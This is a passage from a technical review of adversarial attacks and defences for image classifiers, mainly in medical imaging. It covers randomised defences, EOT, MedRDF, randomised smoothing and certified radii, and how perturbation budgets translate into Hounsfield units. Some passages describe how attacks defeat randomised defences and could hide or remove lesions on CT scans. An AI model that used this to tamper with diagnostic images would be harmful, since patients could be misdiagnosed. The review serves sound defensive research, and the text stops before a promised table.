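An adaptive attack on a randomised defence normally includes EOT. If the defence also has a step without a useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run that step as usual but substitute a smooth approximation when they calculate the gradient. For a filter that changes the image only slightly, the gradient can be calculated as if the filter were absent. They also argue that a network isn't more robust just because attacking it takes longer, for example ten seconds instead of one, if the attack succeeds equally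 often.

By 2020, researchers had proposed and broken several more randomised defences. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* calls such defences notoriously difficult to evaluate and concludes that adding randomness rarely helps unless the defence uses it in a principled way.

### The limits of random preprocessing

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, tested whether attackers needed EOT. They repeated the published attacks on five randomised defences without the averaging, otherwise changing only the number and size of the steps. The attacks still succeeded on 96.1% to 100% of images. Against random resizing, the original attack used 1,000 steps with 30 samples each, or 30,000 gradient calculations. An attack with 200 steps and one sample each was just as successful.

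A long attack with small steps averages the random gradients over its course. In the example above, a single run gives the right sign 54% of the time, so over 400 steps the pixel moves the right way about 216 times and the wrong way about 184 times. As long as the true gradient keeps the same sign, the pixel ends up shifted in the direction that helps the attack. Gao and colleagues still recommend EOT for testing defences with more randomness.

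More randomness, however, lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Designers usually respond by training the network on randomised images until the random changes no longer affect its answers, but then the changes no longer affect an attack either.

Gao and colleagues prove this trade-off in a simple model where each image is a single number. The two classes are centred at −1 and +1, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier decides by the sign of the number. The defence adds random noise with an average of 1, which also shifts the images relative to the boundary. For an attack budget of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give these percentages:

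| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Share of correct answers that survive the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 84 | 69 | 82 |
| Noise added, boundary unchanged | 71 | 61 | 86 |
| Noise added, boundary refitted | 76 | 64 | 84 |
| Noise added, boundary refitted, majority vote over many runs | 84 | 69 | 82 |

They measure robustness by the last column, which covers only images the classifier got right before the attack. This figure rises when the defence adds noise, then returns to its starting value as the classifier adapts and a majority vote cancels the rest of the noise. Robust accuracy over all images is never higher than it was without the defence. The apparent gain comes from leaving out images that the classifier already got wrong because of the noise. Reporting robustness only on initially correct images can therefore make a harmful defence look useful.

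In slides from a talk on this work, Gao concludes that random preprocessing is not promising, except that it makes black-box attacks harder. Square Attack, for example, uses the network's score to decide whether to keep each change, so random variation in the score can lead it to choose wrongly. This could matter in medicine, where Dong and colleagues consider query-only attacks more realistic than white-box ones. However, an attacker can repeat each query and average the scores, so the protection depends on how many queries the system allows.

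### Tests on medical images

Medical researchers continued to recommend randomisation after Athalye and colleagues broke several randomised defences in 2018. *Addressing Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks in Smart Healthcare Perspectives* (2021) names randomisation and adversarial training as the two main defences for a model in use, but tests neither.

*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) tests a randomised defence on medical images. The method works with an existing network without retraining. It makes 10,000 noisy copies of each image, filters them and returns the network's most common answer, or no answer if the vote is too close. The main version uses salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, and a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood.

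On chest X-rays showing COVID-19, another viral pneumonia or neither, an undefended ResNet-50 had an accuracy of 92.6% on clean images and 0.0% after 100 steps of PGD at 8/255. With MedRDF, a noise filter, accuracy was 91.6% on clean images and 91.2% under the same attack. Adversarial training, the standard defence, had only 61.4% accuracy under that attack, so MedRDF appeared to beat it by about 30 percentage points.

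Other figures in the paper suggest that the attack was weak. With the noise level raised from 0.1 to 0.15, accuracy on the X-rays was higher under attack at 16/255 (89.4%) than without an attack (77.4%). On ResNet-18, a one-step attack reduced accuracy to 84.6%, but 100 steps of PGD reduced it only to 89.6%. RayS, which uses only the predicted label, reduced it to 86.6%, although the difference from PGD could be due to chance.

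The probable reason is that PGD attacked the network alone rather than the whole defence. For the test with different noise levels, Xu and colleagues describe the altered images as made on ResNet-50, the network inside the defence, without the noise, filter and vote around it. The result shows that MedRDF protects against images made without accounting for it, which is useful against an attacker who doesn't know it is there, but it is little evidence of protection against one who does. That attacker would pass noisy, filtered copies through the network at every step and average the gradients, and none of the five attacks in the paper does this.

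SPSA, one of the five attacks, estimates gradients from the network's outputs, so it could average out some of the noise if it were run against the whole system. Xu and colleagues ran it for 100 steps with a batch of 128 queries. At their reported speed of 3.8 seconds per X-ray, attacking the whole system this way would take more than 13 hours per image, so they probably attacked something simpler or used far fewer copies.

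They also tried random resizing and padding on the same X-rays. On ResNet-50, clean accuracy with this defence was only 53.0%, and 100 steps of PGD lowered it to 50.6%. They argue that resizing can erase lesions that occupy only a few pixels, a risk that Dong and colleagues also raise for preprocessing in general. Lost lesions are unlikely to fully explain the low accuracy, because on ResNet-18 a vote over randomly shrunken copies had a clean accuracy of 90.8%, compared with 66.2% for random resizing and padding. The network may have classified padded images poorly because it had not been trained on any.

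The wider medical literature has the same gap in testing. Dong and colleagues list the attacks used to evaluate about 70 medical defences, and EOT is not among them. Most of those defences are not randomised and don't need it, and some papers may have averaged their gradients without naming the technique. But the list gives no evidence that anyone has tested a randomised medical defence against EOT, which broke similar defences on photographs.

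### Repeated submissions and repeatable answers

Randomness also gives an attacker extra chances, because they can submit the same altered image repeatedly without using gradients or changing it further. Suppose a defended network classifies a particular altered image correctly on 90% of runs. If the attacker submits that image ten times, the probability of at least one error is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In general, if the network is correct with probability p on each submission, the probability of at least one error in N submissions is 1 − pᴺ.

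*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) measured this effect on CIFAR-10 by comparing a majority vote over freshly drawn noise with a vote that used the same noise every time. As the number of submissions grew, the accuracy of the random version fell below that of the fixed one, even with 100 noisy copies in each vote. The threat exists only if the attacker can resubmit an image and needs just one wrong answer. It also shrinks quickly as the vote becomes more decisive. If each submission has a 99.9% chance of being classified correctly, ten attempts produce at least one error only about 1% of the time.

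The same variation is a clinical problem even without an attack. If a system recommends referral on 90% of runs for a given scan, two runs on that scan will disagree 18% of the time. A doctor who sees both answers can't tell whether the second is a correction or another random draw. If the patient is later harmed, an investigator who reruns the system on the same scan may not get the answer the doctor saw.

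*Stochastic Security* (2020) bases its decision on an average over many runs, so that an error is due to the altered image rather than chance. Averaging gives a stable decision for most scans, but not for those where the runs are almost evenly split. If single runs detect disease 52% of the time, two separate majority votes of 101 runs each will still disagree about 45% of the time. With 10,001 runs each, they will almost always agree.

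MedRDF also outputs a measure of how decisive the vote was, calculated as the winning class's lead, as a share of all copies, times the number of classes. In the three-class X-ray test, Xu and colleagues recommend that a doctor review any case with a value below 1, which means a lead of less than a third of the copies. On unaltered X-rays with ResNet-50, 8.6% of cases did not get a correct answer. This rule flagged most of them (7.2% of all cases), and the other 1.4% were wrong answers with a clear majority.

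A simpler remedy is to fix the random seed, the number from which a computer generates its random draws. The same scan then always gets the same answer, and a persistent attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. But the defence is no longer random, so an attacker who learns the seed can calculate exact gradients, as for any ordinary network. Some voting methods also lose their mathematical guarantee, because it depends on fresh noise. A hospital could instead draw a new seed for each scan and store it with the result. An investigator could then reproduce the original answer, although resubmitting the scan might still produce a different one.

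Lucas and colleagues found that fixing the seed often reduces robustness only slightly on photographs. When each vote used at least about five noisy copies, the fixed and random versions were almost equally robust to PGD, even though the attacker knew the fixed noise. The two versions also gave nearly identical results for a defence that adds noise and then refines the image with an energy-based model, which scores how much an image resembles the training data.

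The exception was DiffPure, which adds noise and then removes it with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise in stages. Its robust accuracy was 88% with random noise and 67% with a single fixed seed. Alternating between two seeds gave 83%, and cycling through three matched the random version. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection comes from the noise removal. The 21-point difference between random and fixed noise could be real protection, or the attack may have worked poorly against changing noise. An attacker can average over all the noise patterns when there are only three, so an adaptive attack could settle the question.

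They recommend that anyone who proposes a randomised defence also test a fixed-seed version. Standard attacks can be run on that version without modification, and RobustBench's ban on randomised defences would not exclude it. Testing MedRDF this way would require fixing the noise in all 10,000 copies and attacking the complete system, including the filter and the vote.

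## Randomised smoothing and the certified radius

Random noise does little to hide a network's gradient, because an attacker can average it out, but it can help prove that a classification is stable. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and returns the majority answer. A slight change to the image can shift the vote only slightly, and there is a known limit to the shift. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, worked out the exact limit, and the medical work on certified answers builds on their result. The certified radius is the L2 distance within which the majority answer provably stays the same, at a stated level of confidence.

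### From a vote to a radius

The noise is Gaussian: each pixel value gets its own random amount, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The smoothed classifier's answer is the class that the underlying network f returns most often on such copies. Nobody can calculate those probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates them:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies (Cohen and colleagues used 100) and take the most common class as the candidate answer.
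2. Classify a much larger, fresh set of copies (they used 100,000) and count how many get the candidate answer.
3. From that count, calculate a lower bound p on the true probability of the candidate, at a chosen confidence such as 99.9%.
4. If p is above one half, return the candidate with the radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a probability into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. The second step uses fresh copies because reusing the copies used to pick the winning class would exaggerate its lead.

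Suppose σ is 0.25 and the classifier gives the same answer for 9,930 of 10,000 noisy copies. The lower bound on the probability of that answer, at 99.9% confidence, is then about 0.99, and the certified radius R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

### Why no attack inside the radius can succeed

Adding any change δ to the image shifts all of its noisy copies by the length of δ. The network gave the candidate answer on at least 99% of the original copies. Certifying that answer for the changed image requires a bound on how many of the shifted copies could fall where the network answers differently.

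In the worst case, the network puts its 1% of other answers where the move will do the most damage. Those are the points that the moved cloud reaches much more often than the original one did, and they lie furthest out in the direction of δ. The worst possible network therefore has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, at a distance of σ · Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. For that network, the probability of the candidate answer after the change is

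Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

For any network with p = 0.99 and σ = 0.25, a change of length 0.3 lowers the candidate class's probability from 99% to 87% at worst, so it is still the most likely class. The worst-case probability reaches 50% at a length of 0.58, which is the certified radius.

The argument holds for any network and any method of finding δ, including PGD, AutoAttack, expectation over transformation and attacks not yet invented. The certified radius is therefore a lower bound on the margin, which the search in IMA cannot provide. For a linear classifier, it equals the margin, apart from sampling error. Cohen and colleagues also proved that the formula can't be improved without knowing more about the network than its vote.

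### How large the radius is

A change of length 0.58, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image, alters each pixel by about 0.7 grey levels. On a colour image of the same size, it alters each value by about 0.4. The undefended retinopathy classifier of Ma and colleagues failed completely under an attack nominally allowed one grey level per value. On the greyscale image, such an attack can have a length of up to 0.88, so a certified radius of 0.58 doesn't rule it out.

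The largest R that can be certified grows slowly with the number of copies, n. Even if all n copies agree, the lower bound at 99.9% confidence is only 0.001^(1/n). With σ = 0.25, this limits R to about 0.62 for 1,000 copies, 0.80 for 10,000 and 0.95 for 100,000, however robust the network is.

The other way to get a larger radius is to add more noise, but σ = 0.25 already typically changes each pixel by 64 grey levels. A network trained without noise classifies such images badly, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy images. They report certified accuracy on ImageNet, which is the share of test images that the smoothed classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least a given size. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 49% at a radius of 0.5, and clean accuracy was 67%. With σ = 1, certified accuracy was 12% at a radius of 3, and clean accuracy was 44%.

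Larger images are expected to tolerate more noise, since a network can average over more pixels showing the same thing. This should help with detecting an enlarged heart, but less with a finding only a few pixels across, which gives the network much less to average.

### Certified segmentation

A segmentation network labels every pixel, which makes certification difficult in two ways. A single unstable pixel would prevent the whole image from being certified, and the small chances of error in thousands of separate tests add up to a large one. SegCertify, introduced in *Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2021), can abstain on individual pixels. It keeps a pixel's label only if it can show that the label's probability under noise exceeds a threshold τ. It also corrects for the number of tests, so that the stated confidence applies to all the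 kept labels together. These labels share one certified radius, σ · Φ⁻¹(τ).

*Certification of Deep Learning Models for Medical Image Segmentation* (Laousy, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) applies randomised smoothing to five public datasets of chest X-rays, skin lesions and colonoscopy images. It adds a diffusion model, trained on ordinary photographs, that denoises each noisy copy before it goes to the segmentation network, so the segmentation network needs no training on noisy images. The proof still holds because it makes no assumptions about f, which can be a denoiser followed by a network.

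The table gives certified Dice scores (%) for one network, ResUNet++, at the lowest and highest noise levels. The first three columns come from JSRT, a set of 247 chest X-rays, a fifth of which were used for testing.

| Method | σ | Radius | Lungs | Heart | Clavicles | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoising first | 0.25 | 0.17 | 95 | 93 | 78 | 85 |
| Denoising first | 1.00 | 0.67 | 90 | 87 | 28 | 77 |
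| SegCertify | 0.25 | 0.17 | 96 | 93 | 83 | 79 |
| SegCertify | 1.00 | 0.67 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Without noise or defence, the same network scored 97 on lungs, 94 on the heart and 93 on the clavicles. Under heavy noise, the scores for the lungs and heart remain high, but the score for the clavicles, the smallest structures in the test, does not. Laousy and colleagues also saw blurred edges around skin lesions and suspect that denoising removes fine detail. The clavicle scores are probably the better guide for a radiologist looking for a small nodule.

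SegCertify's collapse at σ = 1 is weaker evidence than it seems, because its network had trained only on noise of 0.25. Cohen and colleagues trained a separate network for each level. At 0.25, where the comparison is fair, SegCertify was slightly ahead on the X-rays and behind on the skin images. Training on noise lowered the network's lung score on unaltered X-rays from 97 to 91. Denoising also failed with DeepLabV2, a different segmentation network, whose lung score on another X-ray set fell from 80 at σ = 0.25 to 4 at σ = 1, while an ordinary U-Net's stayed at 89.

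The certified Dice score overstates performance in all these results because it ignores pixels on which the system abstained, and those tend to be the difficult ones along the edges. On JSRT, the denoising method abstained on 5% of pixels at the lowest noise level and 12% at the highest, which is a large area compared with the clavicles.

The radii are also very small. A radius of 0.67, spread evenly over a greyscale X-ray of 512 by 512 pixels, is a third of a grey level per pixel, and 0.17 is less than a tenth. This is partly because Laousy and colleagues used only 100 noisy copies per image, with τ set at 0.75. Raising τ to 0.9 would nearly double the radius, but with 262,144 pixels to test, 100 copies would be too few to certify any pixel, even if they all agreed everywhere.

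### MedRDF votes without a proof

MedRDF also takes a vote over noisy copies of a scan, and Xu and colleagues say that randomised smoothing inspired it. It uses the test that Cohen and colleagues apply to plain predictions, abstaining if the gap between the two most common answers could be due to chance.

That test shows that the answer returned for one image is very probably the one that a vote over infinitely many copies would give. It doesn't cover the same scan after an attacker has altered it, which would require a lower bound on the winner's probability and a theorem that turns the bound into a distance. MedRDF doesn't calculate this distance, and the formula above wouldn't apply to its main version, because salt-and-pepper noise isn't Gaussian. The evidence for its robustness therefore comes from attack results, and the attack probably left out the noise, the filter and the vote.

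MedRDF's predictions could be certified, even with its median filter, if it used Gaussian noise and a lower bound on the top class's probability. However, accuracy can fall quickly as the noise increases. On the COVID-19 X-rays, MedRDF's clean accuracy was 91.6% at a noise level of 0.1 but 30.0% at 0.3, no better than guessing among three classes. On DermaMNIST, a set of skin images reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, its clean accuracy was 69.0% at the noise level Xu and colleagues chose, and its accuracy after seven steps of PGD was 67.3%.

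A vote also needs far fewer copies than a certificate. Going from 100 copies to 100,000 raised MedRDF's clean accuracy on the X-rays only from 91.2% to 91.4%, while the time per image rose from 0.1 to 87.6 seconds. The extra copies would have changed a certified radius substantially.

### Medical vision-language models

A vision-language model learns from pairs of images and captions, and classifies a new image by finding the description that fits it best. Retraining one on noisy images takes a great deal of data and computing. *PromptSmooth* (Hussein, Shamshad and colleagues, 2024) leaves the model unchanged and adjusts the numerical codes that stand for the words in the descriptions. The few-shot version learns these codes from 16 labelled images per class with noise added. The zero-shot version uses no labels and adjusts the codes separately for each test image, so that the model gives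 confident and consistent answers on 100 noisy copies of it. The full method does both.

They certified 500 test images per dataset, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table shows certified accuracy (%) on KatherColon, a nine-class set of colon tissue images, with the best of four noise levels at each radius. Denoised smoothing puts a specially trained denoiser in front of the model, while diffusion smoothing uses a ready-made diffusion model as the denoiser.

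| Method | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written descriptions | 49.4 | 20.8 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Denoised smoothing | 48.2 | 31.0 | 17.4 | 14.6 |
| Diffusion smoothing | 57.0 | 41.0 | 26.0 | 16.0 |
| PromptSmooth, few-shot | 78.2 | 52.2 | 26.4 | 17.6 |
| PromptSmooth, zero-shot | 53.4 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 27.4 |
| PromptSmooth, both | 81.8 | 74.8 | 48.4 | 45.6 |

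The results in the last two rows may not be certified. The theorem assumes that the same fixed network classifies both the original image and the altered one. If the system readjusts itself to each image, altering the image also alters the network, and the vote on the original no longer limits the vote on the altered copy. The proof would need an extra step to cover this. The few-shot codes stay fixed after training, so the ordinary theorem applies to them, but their advantage over diffusion smoothing nearly disappears at a radius of 1.

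The certificates are of little use on chest X-rays. On a three-class pneumonia task, the full method had a clean accuracy of 34.6% and a certified accuracy of 33.4% at a radius of 0.5. The zero-shot version scored 33.4% on both. A model that gives nearly every X-ray the same label would get similar scores if the classes are about equally common.

### Work from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has mostly extended smoothing to new kinds of output. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, deal with models that write text, where two noisy copies of an input rarely produce the same sentence. They sort the responses into classes, such as harmful and harmless, and certify the class. *SafeMed-R1* (2025) applies smoothing to a model that answers questions about medical images. It adds noise only to the image and takes the most common answer, so the guarantee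 doesn't cover attacks that reword the question.

*CalCErt* (Fillioux, Christodoulidis and colleagues, 2026) examines a classifier's confidence rather than its predicted class. A well-calibrated classifier is right on, for example, 80% of the cases where it reports 80% confidence. CalCErt gives an upper limit on how far an attack of L2 length 0.1 can push the reported confidence away from the actual accuracy. It was tested on 11 tasks from MedMNIST, a collection of small medical images. On the eight tasks where test images resembled the training images, the limit held for 90% to 99% of the confidence ranges. On the other three, where training and test data differed, it held for far fewer, as few as 23% with a ResNet-18.

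CalCErt doesn't give a proof in the sense of Cohen and colleagues, because it uses the gradient of the confidence at the image itself to estimate how fast the confidence can change, and the gradient may be much steeper a short distance away. Large-margin losses have the same weakness. Fillioux and colleagues cite only two earlier works on certification in medical imaging, the 2023 segmentation study and PromptSmooth, which suggests that the field is still small.

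### Cost, abstentions and other kinds of change

Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image using 100,000 noisy copies on a 2018 graphics card. At that speed, a CT scan of 300 slices would take about nine hours. Newer hardware and some newer methods are faster. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report needing nearly ten times less computation per image on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

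A hospital could also certify a test set once, then classify each patient's image by a vote over a small number of noisy copies. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds. But these predictions have no certified radius, and the classifier abstains more often when it uses fewer copies. On ImageNet, it abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

An attacker can cause abstentions even inside the certified radius. In the example above, a change of length 0.57 could leave the correct answer with as little as 52% of the vote. The system would then abstain, because 100 copies are too few to establish such a narrow majority. If abstentions go to a radiologist, the patient is safe and the attack only creates extra work, though possibly a lot. Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the winning answer keeps a clear lead. Requiring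 60% of the vote would reduce the radius in the example from 0.58 to 0.52, and 1,000 copies would then nearly always produce an answer.

The main remedy for the loss of accuracy under noise is to denoise images before classifying them. This works only as well as the network handles denoised images, which differ from those it was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) tries to correct that mismatch. In medical imaging, a denoiser trained on photographs may also smooth away a small lesion.

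The guarantee also covers only changes that are small in L2. Brightening a 224 by 224 greyscale scan by ten grey levels gives an L2 change of 8.8, about 15 times the radius in the example, although a radiologist would read both versions the same way. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* (2021) instead randomises the strength of a gamma correction, which adjusts contrast by raising every pixel value to a power, and certifies a range of such corrections. It also allows for the rounding errors from saving the result as an ordinary image file. Each such certificate covers only its own type of change, so a hospital would have to decide beforehand which changes matter. A large L2 radius can be too broad, because it may include changes big enough to cover a lesion.

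### A certified answer can be wrong

The theorem guarantees that the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same within the certified radius, whether or not that answer is correct. If the classifier misses a tumour and 99% of the noisy copies agree with it, the wrong answer gets the same radius as a correct one with the same agreement. Certified accuracy does account for correctness, but it can only be measured on labelled test images. For a new patient, the hospital gets an answer and a radius, and has to judge from earlier validation how likely the answer is to be right.

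Hussein and colleagues report clean and certified accuracy, neither of which separates missed disease from false alarms. If 6% of patients have a collapsed lung, a program that answers "no finding" on every chest X-ray has a certified accuracy of 94% at any radius, given enough noise, because its answer never changes. Its certified sensitivity is zero. Reporting certified sensitivity and specificity would need no new theory, since they use the same count as certified accuracy, restricted to patients with the disease for sensitivity and to those without it for specificity.

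At a stated confidence of 99.9%, up to one certificate in 1,000 may also be wrong on average, so a service that certifies 10,000 scans a year should allow for about ten radii that are too large. This risk is small compared with the others. *Position* (2025) argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security. In medical imaging, the proofs so far cover changes of less than a grey level per pixel when spread over the image, and an attacker who can alter the file has no reason to keep the changes that small.

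## What counts as a small change in a medical image

A robust accuracy or certified radius is meaningful only if no change within the budget alters the correct answer. RobustBench assumes this holds for photographs at 8/255, and medical researchers have largely kept its numbers. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* uses 4/255, then checks its conclusions at 8/255 because that budget is common for photographs. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) tests medical classifiers at budgets from 2/255 to 32/255. White-box attacks on its convolutional networks succeeded 93.1% to 94.1% of the time across that range. The paper concludes that budget and success are decoupled, but a simpler explanation is that even 2/255 was more than the attacks needed.

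Budgets can also differ widely within one study. In *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022), the largest budget is 0.01 for skin images and 0.32 for fundus images and chest X-rays. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 3 grey levels for the skin images and 82 for the others. A budget's significance for a diagnosis depends on how the scan was converted to pixels.

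### Grey levels and Hounsfield units

CT measures how strongly tissue absorbs X-rays, in Hounsfield units (HU), with water at 0 and air at −1,000. To display a scan, software picks a range of HU, called the window, and stretches it from black to white. Radiologists use a wide window for the lungs and a narrow one for the brain, where tissues differ very little. The same budget in grey levels therefore allows very different changes in HU:

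| L-infinity budget | Chest window, 1,500 HU wide | Brain window, 80 HU wide |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 5.9 HU | 0.3 HU |
| 4/255 | 23.5 HU | 1.3 HU |
| 8/255 | 47.1 HU | 2.5 HU |

On the chest window, a change of 8/255 is well above the scanner's noise. *Improved precision of noise estimation in CT with a volume-based approach* measured noise as the standard deviation of HU values inside the windpipes of 49 patients. The median was 21 HU at the regular dose and 33 HU at an ultra-low dose.

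A change of 47 HU can also hide an object completely. In *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, Balli, Stendardo and colleagues (2026) attacked a network that detects faint cylinders, with a contrast of 45 or 55 HU, in a plastic test object. With a budget of 47 HU, an attacker could lower every pixel of a 45 HU cylinder to the level of its surroundings. The attacker could also hide a 55 HU cylinder by lowering it by 28 HU and raising its surroundings by 27 HU. In general, an L-infinity budget of ε can remove any contrast up to 2ε.

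On the brain window, a change of 8/255 is only 2.5 HU, which is below the noise. *Evaluation of Radiation Dose and Image Quality in Clinical Routine Protocols* cites noise measurements of 3.5 to 5.7 HU across scanners and protocols. It also gives a tolerance of ±7 HU for a scanner's central reading, so a scanner can be off by more than 2.5 HU and still pass. But the textbook difference between grey and white matter is only about 5 to 10 HU, and an early stroke shows up as a partial loss of that difference. An attacker who lowers the grey matter and raises the white matter by 2.5 HU each removes 5 HU of it.

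Noise is a poor standard for judging whether a change is small, because it varies randomly from pixel to pixel and the eye averages much of it out. Over a patch of 400 pixels, independent noise of 5 HU averages to 0.25 HU, so a shift of 2.5 HU across the patch is ten times the remaining noise. Averaging is less effective in real scans because neighbouring pixels share some of their noise, but a coordinated change can still alter a reading while staying below the noise level in every pixel.

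Differences between scanners are also not enough to define a small change. In *Harmonized low‐dose computed tomographic protocols for quantitative lung imaging*, the average reading for one standard foam differed from the reference by between 0.4 and 62.3 HU, depending on the scanner. For a sample of pig lung, the difference was at most 2.9 HU. An offset like this shifts the whole foam block by the same amount and preserves any pattern inside it, whereas an attacker with a budget of 47 HU can change each pixel by a different amount.

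Many papers leave out the information needed for these comparisons. Balli and colleagues give their budgets as fractions of a normalised image, and describe changes of up to about 0.05 as imperceptible. A change of 0.05 would be 20 HU if the image spanned 400 HU, enough to remove most of the contrast of the fainter cylinders, and 75 HU if it spanned 1,500 HU, more than the contrast of any of the cylinders.

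### What rounding to 8 bits removes

CT scanners usually store at least 12 bits per pixel, or 4,096 possible values, typically one for each HU. Many networks receive an 8-bit copy with only 256 values. On the 1,500 HU chest window, each grey level then covers about 5.9 HU, and finer differences disappear. The 80 HU brain window has fewer whole HU values than grey levels, so the copy loses nothing inside the window. Pixels below the window become black and those above it become white, so an alteration that leaves a pixel on the same side of the window disappears.

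Whether a small change to an image survives depends on when the attacker makes it. If the image already consists of whole grey levels, a change of less than half a level is lost when the pixel values are rounded again. *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks* reports that a maximum change of 0.00125 per pixel reduced one skin-lesion classifier's accuracy by 24%. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that is about a third of an 8-bit grey level, so saving the altered image as an 8-bit file would undo the attack. It would work only for someone who can change the pixel values after the file is read and before they reach the network.

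Rounding is less likely to remove an attack made on the 12-bit original. If an attacker changes every pixel of a 224 by 224 chest image by 2 HU before the conversion to 8 bits, each pixel changes by about a third of a grey level. If the original values are spread evenly between the levels, a third of the pixels move by a full level and the rest round to the same level as before, so the average change is still a third of a level. For a linear classifier whose weights are all the same size, the rounding would typically alter the attack's total effect on the score by less than 1%.

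Rounding to 8 bits also uses up much of a certified radius. It shifts a 224 by 224 pixel greyscale image by an L2 distance of about 0.25, and a 512 by 512 one, the usual size of a CT slice, by about 0.58, which is the whole certified radius in the worked example of randomised smoothing. A certificate for an archived scan may therefore not cover an 8-bit copy exported from it. *Certified Robustness via Randomized Smoothing over Multiplicative Parameters of Input Transformations* found a similar problem with photographs of only 32 by 32 pixels. Its classifier had to be robust to L2 changes of 0.18 to cover the 8-bit rounding error in 90% of cases, and this extra requirement lowered certified accuracy considerably.

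### Larger images

A linear classifier shows the effect of image size most simply. As in the earlier margin examples, an attacker with an L-infinity budget of ε can change its score by at most ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If the d weights, one per pixel value, are equal in magnitude and have an L2 norm of 1, each has magnitude 1/√d. Their absolute values then add up to √d, so the largest change is ε√d. A 224 by 224 colour image has 49 times as many values as a 32 by 32 colour image, so the same budget can change the score seven times as much. With an L2 budget of ε, the largest change is ε at any image size.

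*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) proves a similar rule for many common deep networks at the start of training. Designers usually set the initial weights at random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, so the weights' total L2 size stays roughly constant as the image grows.

Training can prevent a larger image from giving the attacker an advantage. If someone enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a 7 by 7 block, a network can average each block and then proceed exactly as it did on the small image. Each weight is divided by 49, but there are 49 times as many, so the sum of their absolute values stays the same and the attacker gains nothing. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) proves more generally that enlarging images in this way does not change how vulnerable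 the best possible classifier is, provided that the L2 budget grows in proportion to the image's width.

Ordinary training doesn't find this solution. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to as much as 256 by 256 pixels, their networks' vulnerability still grew with the square root of the number of pixel values. Stronger adversarial training weakened this relationship and eventually removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* reports a similar result for enlarged handwritten digits. It also compares digits and CIFAR-10 photographs with nearly the same number of pixel values, and the photographs were far easier to attack. The paper attributes this to the photographs' greater complexity, so size alone is a weak guide to how easily a scan can be attacked.

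Copied pixels add no detail, unlike the pixels of a sharper scan. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, instead shrank high-resolution photographs to four sizes and trained separate networks on each size. On pictures of vegetable seeds, they measured the change needed to fool the most robust network on 90% of the images it classified correctly. This change was typically 6.6 grey levels per value at 64 by 64 pixels and 1.7 at 400 by 400. The fourfold drop is smaller than the sixfold drop the square-root rule predicts. The researchers leave open whether the images or the networks are the cause.

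Other experiments with photographs had mostly similar results. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) also found that vulnerability rose with resolution in pictures of dogs and churches. But *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) found that very small images were also less robust under most attacks.

A hospital can't rely on shrinking its images to protect against adversarial examples. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that adversarial training gave a better balance of accuracy and robustness on full-sized photographs than on shrunken ones. Losing detail is more serious in medicine, since reducing a chest X-ray from 2,048 pixels across to 224 shrinks a 10-pixel-wide nodule to about one pixel.

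### Lesions that fit inside the budget

Suppose a nodule covers 10 by 10 pixels and is 0.1 brighter than its surroundings on a scale from 0 to 1. Replacing it with background changes 100 pixels by 0.1 each, so the L2 change is √(100 × 0.1²) = 1.0. A model with a certified radius of 1.5 on that image must classify it the same way with or without the nodule. If the model is meant to detect nodules and this is the only one, one of the two classifications is wrong.

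A model that correctly reports the nodule with a certified radius of 1.5 will still report one after the nodule has gone, and a model that correctly clears a healthy scan with that radius will still clear it after someone adds such a nodule. Certified accuracy counts both original answers as successes. Hussein and colleagues reported certified accuracy at a radius of 1.5 for their colon tissue images.

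L2 and L-infinity budgets allow an attacker to remove different kinds of lesion. The table shows the change needed to replace four square lesions with background.

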